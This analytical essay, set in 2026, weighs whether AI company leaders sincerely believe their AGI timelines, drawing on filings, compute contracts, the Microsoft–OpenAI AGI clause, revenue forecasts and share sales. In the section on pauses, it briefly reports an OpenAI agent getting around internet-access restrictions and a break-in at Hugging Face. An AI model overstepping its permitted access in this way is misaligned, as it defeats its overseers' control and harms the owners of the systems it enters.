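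The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company's core plan was "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Later that autumn, Anthropic amended the filing to say that, by its internal estimates, it might soon meet its safety policy's threshold for AI greatly speeding up its progress, though no current model had crossed it. The Arabic news site Elbadil reported this, along with Anthropic's admission that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

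"Soon" is vaguer than the forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% in May 2026. In the amended filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude *safely* to build successive models without meaningful human oversight. The two statements don't contradict each other, because Clark was talking about what AI will be able to do and the filing was about what Anthropic expected to be able to do safely. But only the interview gives a percentage and a year.

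Legal incentives also shape the filing, so it doesn't simply show the founders' true opinion without the salesmanship. In the risk section, a company is punished mainly for leaving something out, so its lawyers will mention a dangerous breakthrough even if they consider it unlikely. In the description of the business, exaggeration is the bigger legal risk, so claims about Powerful AI there deserve more weight. Some sceptics Elbadil quoted thought the language about self-improving AI was partly marketing even in the risk section.

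The tone on danger did change with the audience. thezvi thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company. The Straits Times thought Anthropic had repeatedly told investors that its success depended on getting through those dangers. Both readings are possible, since a lawyer can list a catastrophe on one page of a filing that barely discusses it elsewhere. But if thezvi is right, the theory that companies advertise danger to make their models look powerful is weaker, because Anthropic would have toned the danger down in the document meant to sell its shares.

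### Calls for a slowdown, and actual pauses

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026. Asking for slower AI development seems to go against a company's own interest, but Marcus suspected marketing, and Sacks suspected an attempt to hold back competitors. Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

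Most of this required them to give up nothing. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and thezvi read the prospectus as confirming that it would not slow down alone. A pause that binds everybody would also keep the leading companies in the lead, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable. But a chief executive who sincerely feared falling behind a less careful rival would ask for the same thing, so his agreeing to stop if everyone else does is very weak evidence about his motives or his timeline.

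Actual pauses are better evidence, because a company that pauses loses time and revenue. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September it stopped training its most capable models again after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

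Sacks's explanation doesn't fit these decisions, because OpenAI was holding back its own product while competitors kept selling theirs. Legal and commercial pressure could explain them instead. After the break-in at Hugging Face, and with politicians asking questions, OpenAI had both kinds of reasons to get its agents under control, whatever it thought about AGI.

The pauses therefore support the leaders' claim that current systems are hard to control, but they are much weaker evidence about their AGI dates, because a company would have to keep its agents out of other people's computers even if AGI were thirty years away.

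### The sceptics' interests

Some of the best-known doubters also have money at stake. Yann LeCun, who says large language models are a dead end, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His investors do better if he is right about large language models.

His opinion should now count for less under the critics' rule. But he said the same thing for years at Meta, which was spending heavily on large language models and had good reason to prefer a more enthusiastic chief scientist. That his view didn't change when his incentive reversed is good evidence that he means it, for the same reason that Legg's old blog posts are good evidence of Legg's sincerity.

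Jensen Huang is a different sort of sceptic. He says AGI has already arrived, by his own undemanding definition, but dismisses much of the alarm about where AI is heading. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the companies in the AI race, so it benefits if customers think AI is extremely useful and governments don't see it as a reason to restrict chip sales. Huang's opinions closely fit that interest, but he may still hold them sincerely. He has spent three decades in a business where optimism about computing was usually rewarded.

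Anyone who ignores Altman because he sells AI should therefore be careful about quoting Huang against him.

### What is left of the charge of lying

Legg's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are hard to explain as deliberate lies. Legg would have had to choose a false date before he had a company to fund, then keep to it for about fifteen years. Kokotajlo would have had to keep promoting OpenAI's sales pitch after risking most of his savings for the right to criticize the company. Shared belief easily explains both cases. People who already thought AGI was near went to work on it, and some of them ended up in charge. This also explains Altman's first email to Musk, which he wrote before OpenAI existed.

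The best evidence, however, comes from people who aren't at the centre of the dispute. Nobody has published a dated private forecast by Altman, Amodei or Musk to compare with the public ones. For Amodei, the prospectus at least gives the same ambitious target under legal liability. The case for sincerity about *dates* is much weaker for Musk and Altman, and there is some reason to suspect either of them of shading his forecast to suit the occasion.

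Self-selection also gives her a reason to discount the leaders' timelines even if they are honest, and none of these cases weakens that reason. If OpenAI's prospectus appears in 2027, as expected, it will allow another comparison, between the date Altman gives interviewers and the one he is willing to give shareholders.

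## Whether the companies spent and planned as if the forecasts were true

Outsiders don't know what AGI dates Altman and Amodei privately expect, but they can look at what the two men's companies have agreed to buy. How strongly that spending indicates belief depends on who loses the money if AGI comes late and whether someone who expected only a good software business would have spent as much. The spending also may not imply a date, because a company can prepare for AGI without knowing whether it will take three years or fifteen.

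### OpenAI's contracts and its date for an automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion. The next month he said this would be spent over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The company's revenue was then about $20 billion a year. CNBC reported in February 2026, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. The lower figure may not mean OpenAI had cut its plans, since the $1.4 trillion covered spending to about 2033 and most of it could have been due in the later years.

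OpenAI could not pay such bills from its sales. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in through 2029. Investors would lose most of this money if growth stopped, and suppliers would lose too. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. At the end of that year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, or about three months' worth of that revenue.

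Some of the money also returns to investors as sales. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Amazon's investment is therefore weaker evidence of faith in OpenAI than the same sum from an investor that sold OpenAI nothing.

Someone who privately expected AI to stall would have been foolish to sign these contracts, unless they planned to leave before the payments were due. But a chief executive who expected only that demand for chatbots and coding tools would grow tenfold could also have signed them. The contracts don't imply an AGI date either, because capacity that arrives between 2026 and 2033 would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2035.

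In the same October 2025 post, Altman set a date of March 2028 for OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher and added that the company "may totally fail at this goal". Missing that date would do OpenAI little harm beyond some embarrassment, and an ordinary software company would also like to automate its research. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its spending depends on the goal, but the contracts that could ruin the company don't depend on AGI arriving in any particular year.

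### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's commitments are easier to examine because it had to describe them in its prospectus. They came to $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

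Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. That includes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, thezvi noted. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors. WeWork had a similar mismatch between long leases and short rentals.

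Anthropic would have to roughly triple its revenue to pay for its largest computing deals without spending a larger share of revenue on computing than it did in the second quarter of 2026. Its five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, and keeping that ratio would take about $214 billion of revenue a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, a run rate of $68 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

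Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Someone who expected a fraction of that growth to continue, and had no opinion about AGI, could have signed the same contracts.

How Anthropic uses its computers is more revealing. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 it spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion, or 36% of its revenue, on training, research and internal use. If its leaders thought that models had nearly stopped improving, they could have cut that spending and made a large profit. Competition explains part of the spending, since customers would soon leave a company whose models fell behind. The rest suggests that Anthropic's leaders expect models to keep improving a great deal,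 which is a weaker belief than expecting AGI by 2028.

Anthropic had also used up little of what it raised. By June 30, 2026, thezvi noted, it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share offering was expected to add about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times. The total of about $211 billion would keep the company going for some time if AGI were late, but it covers less than half of what the company owes by 2030.

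### The large technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investments in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after the first quarter. On Patel's podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated the year's total for AI at a little over $1 trillion. He said OpenAI and Anthropic would use about a third of the computing power that came into service that year, much of it in data centres that other companies build and rent to them.

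The four companies make large profits from older businesses such as advertising, retail and cloud computing. Their shareholders would lose a lot if demand for AI were lower than expected, but the companies would probably survive. They would build data centres even if they expected only to rent them out. Anthropic also bears part of the risk, because it has contracts that oblige it to pay for unused capacity.

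The companies' spending doesn't indicate a date for AGI. Data-centre chips become outdated within several years, so the companies buying them need revenue fairly soon, but they could get it from coding tools and better advertising. Alphabet's spending is also poor evidence of what Hassabis believes, since he doesn't set its budget.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that would have changed who got the money if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft could then lose access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). In October 2025 the companies softened these terms. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032 even after confirmation. But confirmation would still end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with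 Microsoft.

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Two months later they dropped the AGI condition. Under the new terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

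A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty, and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Microsoft therefore gave up something valuable partly to remove a risk connected with AGI, which is better evidence than an interview. But the risk was that OpenAI would declare AGI, which could have led to an expensive dispute even if most experts thought the claim was absurd.

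OpenAI gave up its right, under the October terms, to stop paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue once a panel confirmed AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $110 billion in 2029, around the middle of a 2025 forecast, it would owe Microsoft $22 billion for that year without a cap. Under the October terms, confirmation of AGI in 2028 would have saved it the whole amount. Leaders who were sure of AGI by 2028 should have demanded a high price for giving up that right.

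In return, OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, which The Irish Times thought would probably allow its Amazon deal to go ahead. The companies haven't published the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave up the right for too little. A cap too high to matter would suggest that OpenAI's leaders did not expect to convince a panel before 2030 that they had reached AGI, though they might still have expected to build something they would call AGI themselves.

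### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more

In an early 2026 interview with Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel said Amodei's caution about spending would make sense for someone with more moderate timelines. Patel argued that a "country of geniuses" would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expected one soon should want the biggest data centre it could get. Yet Amodei had recently been describing Anthropic's purchases as more responsible than its competitors'.

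Amodei answered that building such an AI and earning money from it are different events. He was 95 to 99% confident that it would exist within ten years, and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three. He was less sure how soon customers would pay for it. The large revenues might follow one or two years later, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. Even a cure for a disease has to be manufactured and approved by regulators before patients receive it.

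Anthropic also has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder (2026). Another two years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Amodei could have reserved computing to match, at $1 trillion a year or $5 trillion over five years. But he said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing on earth could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Even growth of fivefold a year, which would be extraordinary for any other company, would have given him only $250 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill.

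He therefore bought enough for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. He said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and he suspected that some of them had not done the calculation and were signing deals because they sounded cool.

Patel objected that if pharmaceutical companies were slow to hire the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could set them to work on better AI. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on computing would gain much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor spent the $1 trillion.

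Patel also asked why Anthropic's purchases didn't match even the longest version of Amodei's timeline. With human wages at around $50 trillion a year, he thought the company should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry. He said it was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. By these figures, the industry is building on a scale that would suit his forecast, but they don't show whether Anthropic is. Amodei declined to give exact numbers for his own company, but said Patel's guess of about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 was too low.

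Anthropic's plan to become profitable in 2028 seemed odd to Patel for the same reason, since the geniuses might arrive that year and the company could reinvest everything in more of them. Amodei said profit depends mostly on predicting demand correctly. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on computing, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half for training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the company has more computing left over for research and loses money. This explains how a research company can be profitable, but it answers Patel's question only if extra research computing really brings little benefit.

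Amodei's caution was expensive. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. It spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and Rijo reported that a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Amodei had underestimated demand, so the restraint he described to Patel was real.

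### An example of a company that can't afford to be late

Suppose a company has $60 billion in cash and must order its computers two years ahead. It thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will exist when the computers arrive and a 30% chance that it will come a year later. Once AGI exists, each dollar of computing brings in two dollars of revenue. Until then, the company can earn only $100 billion a year, no matter how many computers it has.

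| Computing ordered | First year if AGI is on time | First year if AGI is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion a year | $300 billion profit | $200 billion loss; bankrupt |
| $120 billion a year | $120 billion profit | $20 billion loss; $40 billion in cash left |

The large order has a higher average profit in that year than the small one, $150 billion compared with $78 billion, but it also has a 30% chance of bankrupting the company. If the company will accept at most a 5% chance of bankruptcy, it must be at least 95% sure of the date to place the large order, so at 70% it places the small one.

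A competitor that thinks AGI is twenty years away, but expects its software sales to pass $120 billion a year soon, might place the same small order. An outsider could not tell from the orders which company believed in AGI. Patel's argument is therefore a good objection to someone who claims to be nearly certain of a date, but Amodei had described his estimate of one to three years as a coin toss.

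A large order can also make a company look more certain than it is. If the order fails, the company loses its $60 billion, and its suppliers and lenders lose the other $140 billion. A company with little of its own money at risk might order as much as one that was certain, which is a reason to be careful about treating OpenAI's $1.4 trillion as evidence of confidence.

### The dispute over revenue plans

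In a 2025 discussion of Benjamin Todd's essay, one reader argued that the AI companies' own revenue forecasts were too low to fit "AGI by 2027." Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, with no profit before then. Microsoft was already taking in about $250 billion a year. The reader conceded that businesses adopt new technology slowly and that AI companies can't capture all the value they create, but still expected AGI to bring in far more than $34.5 billion.

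Todd thought the figures for 2027 were consistent with AGI arriving soon. AI revenue was growing two- to fourfold a year, and he expected most of it to come from a few easy markets, especially programming, without widespread automation. AI might then become good enough to help with AI research. The companies could devote most of their computing power to that research for a while and perhaps reach AGI before they sold much more. Revenue would surge only after that. He also expected revenue to lag behind what the models could do, partly because a company can charge only for the advantage its model has over the best free one.

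He found OpenAI's figure for 2029 harder to explain, so he guessed that investors wouldn't believe a higher one. Another commenter asked whether, if so, OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI would come soon and lying when it said AGI would not.

That is a good objection to Todd's explanation, though a revenue forecast isn't a prediction that AGI will be late. If a low forecast counts as salesmanship and a high one as confidence, no forecast can count against the company. Todd's explanation would need independent support, such as an internal budget with higher numbers than the investors saw.

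The same commenter suggested a simpler possible explanation, which is that Altman had lately been talking about "thousands of days". That could mean anything from five and a half years to almost twenty-five. He used the phrase about superintelligence in September 2024, and even 2,000 days from then would end in 2030. A forecast of $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029 is consistent with that timeline, so it doesn't imply that anyone lied to investors.

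Both sides also treated $34.5 billion as more modest than it was. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $1.4 billion in March 2025. Reaching $34.5 billion in 2027, reportedly the company's optimistic case, meant growing about 25-fold, or roughly fourfold a year. Such growth would have been remarkable for a software company, even if the total looked small for a company forecasting AGI.

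By late 2026 the forecasts looked too low. Unnamed sources described Anthropic's plan for 2026 to the Financial Times, and Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO* relayed the report. Axios reported OpenAI's run rate in September 2026.

| Company | Forecast | What happened in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $26 billion for 2026 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months | Company filing |
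| Anthropic | $34.5 billion for 2027 | Run rate of $68 billion | Third-quarter revenue in company filing, multiplied by four |
| OpenAI | $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029 | Run rate near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic probably passed its 2027 figure in October 2026. The comparison for OpenAI is less certain, because a report in mid-August put its run rate at just over $40 billion. Growth of around 70% in seven weeks is possible, but the two reports may have used different measures of revenue.

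These results count in favour of people who took the leaders seriously, and against the idea that the companies inflate every number they give to investors. They are not evidence that AGI has arrived, or even very strong evidence that it is near. Anthropic's run rate is about 0.14% of Patel's rough figure for human wages, $50 trillion a year. A company can earn $68 billion by helping programmers and accountants do their jobs, while AGI on the expert panel's definition would outperform most of them.

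Some of the revenue is even weaker evidence of AI's usefulness to ordinary businesses. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, they probably included other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

### Shares that leaders and staff kept or sold

Amodei held about 240.6 million Anthropic shares before the company's listing in November 2026, including some options and shares he had yet to receive. He planned to sell 3,378,378 of them, or 1.4%, and each of the other six founders planned to sell the same number of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together that is 23,648,646 shares, the same number that existing shareholders were offering in total in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so no other insiders were selling in the offering.

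At the offer price of $83, Amodei's sale was worth about $280 million before fees. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. At that price, his remaining holding was worth about $23 billion. He therefore has a lot to lose if investors change their minds about AI, and a strong incentive to keep them optimistic, since a 1% rise in the share price gains him about $230 million. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, but the remaining fifth of his would still be worth more than $4 billion.

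Keeping 98.6% of his holding is only weak evidence that Amodei believes his AGI forecasts. Underwriters usually stop insiders from selling for some months after a listing, and founders who dump their shares at the offering scare off buyers. Someone who expected Anthropic to become merely a very profitable software company would also have kept the shares. And $280 million is enough to make Amodei rich for life even if AGI never comes.

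Altman, by contrast, told US senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025, the latest date for which there is a clear public account. If he still has none, he does not profit directly from a higher share price, which weakens the simplest charge against him, that he promotes short timelines to enrich himself. He still gains power and reputation when OpenAI raises more money, and he risks little of his own fortune if its contracts turn out to be a mistake.

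In October 2025, a deal that valued OpenAI at $500 billion let its staff sell shares. They sold $6.6 billion worth, although OpenAI had authorized more than $10 billion, according to CNBC. The gap could reflect confidence, as some concluded, but it could equally reflect tax or the fact that many staff had already sold some shares. The sales also don't show when staff expect AGI. An employee who expects it in three years might keep everything because he thinks the price will soar, or sell now because he isn't sure that money will matter much afterwards.

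### Sincerity, confidence and accuracy

The spending makes it hard to believe that the leaders privately think AI is a fad. Their companies will owe enormous sums for years after any funding round, and Amodei would lose most of his wealth if the technology stalled. But this evidence is consistent with a leader privately expecting AGI in 2028, 2035 or later, so it can't show whether his public forecast is a few years earlier than the date he believes.

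A large share sale by a company's leader is a reason for suspicion, but the absence of one doesn't show that the leader is honest. WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, took out hundreds of millions of dollars through share sales and loans before the company's failed listing. Elizabeth Holmes never sold her Theranos shares, and her lawyers emphasized this at her trial, but the jury still convicted her. Someone can be committed to a company and still lie about it, perhaps because they think the lie will give them enough time to make it true.

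Outsiders can learn more about a leader's confidence from the purchases. Amodei says he bought less computing than he would have needed if he were certain that revenue would keep pace with his AGI forecast. His "a year or two" is therefore better read as the hunch he told Patel it was than as a forecast he would stake the whole company on. OpenAI signed much larger contracts relative to its revenue at the time, but investors and suppliers would bear most of any loss, so the size of those contracts is a less reliable guide to Altman's confidence.

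Companies can act on their forecasts and still be wrong. The business owners in the study by Cooper and colleagues had committed themselves too, and they were over-optimistic. Unlike a small shop's spending, AI companies' spending on computing power may itself bring the forecast outcome closer, but only if current methods can lead to AGI, which many outsiders doubt.

A company can correctly predict that a technology will work and still overestimate demand for it. Motorola and its partners spent about $5 billion on Iridium, a satellite network for making phone calls from almost anywhere on Earth. The satellites worked, and service began in November 1998, but too few people bought the phones, and Iridium filed for bankruptcy the following August.
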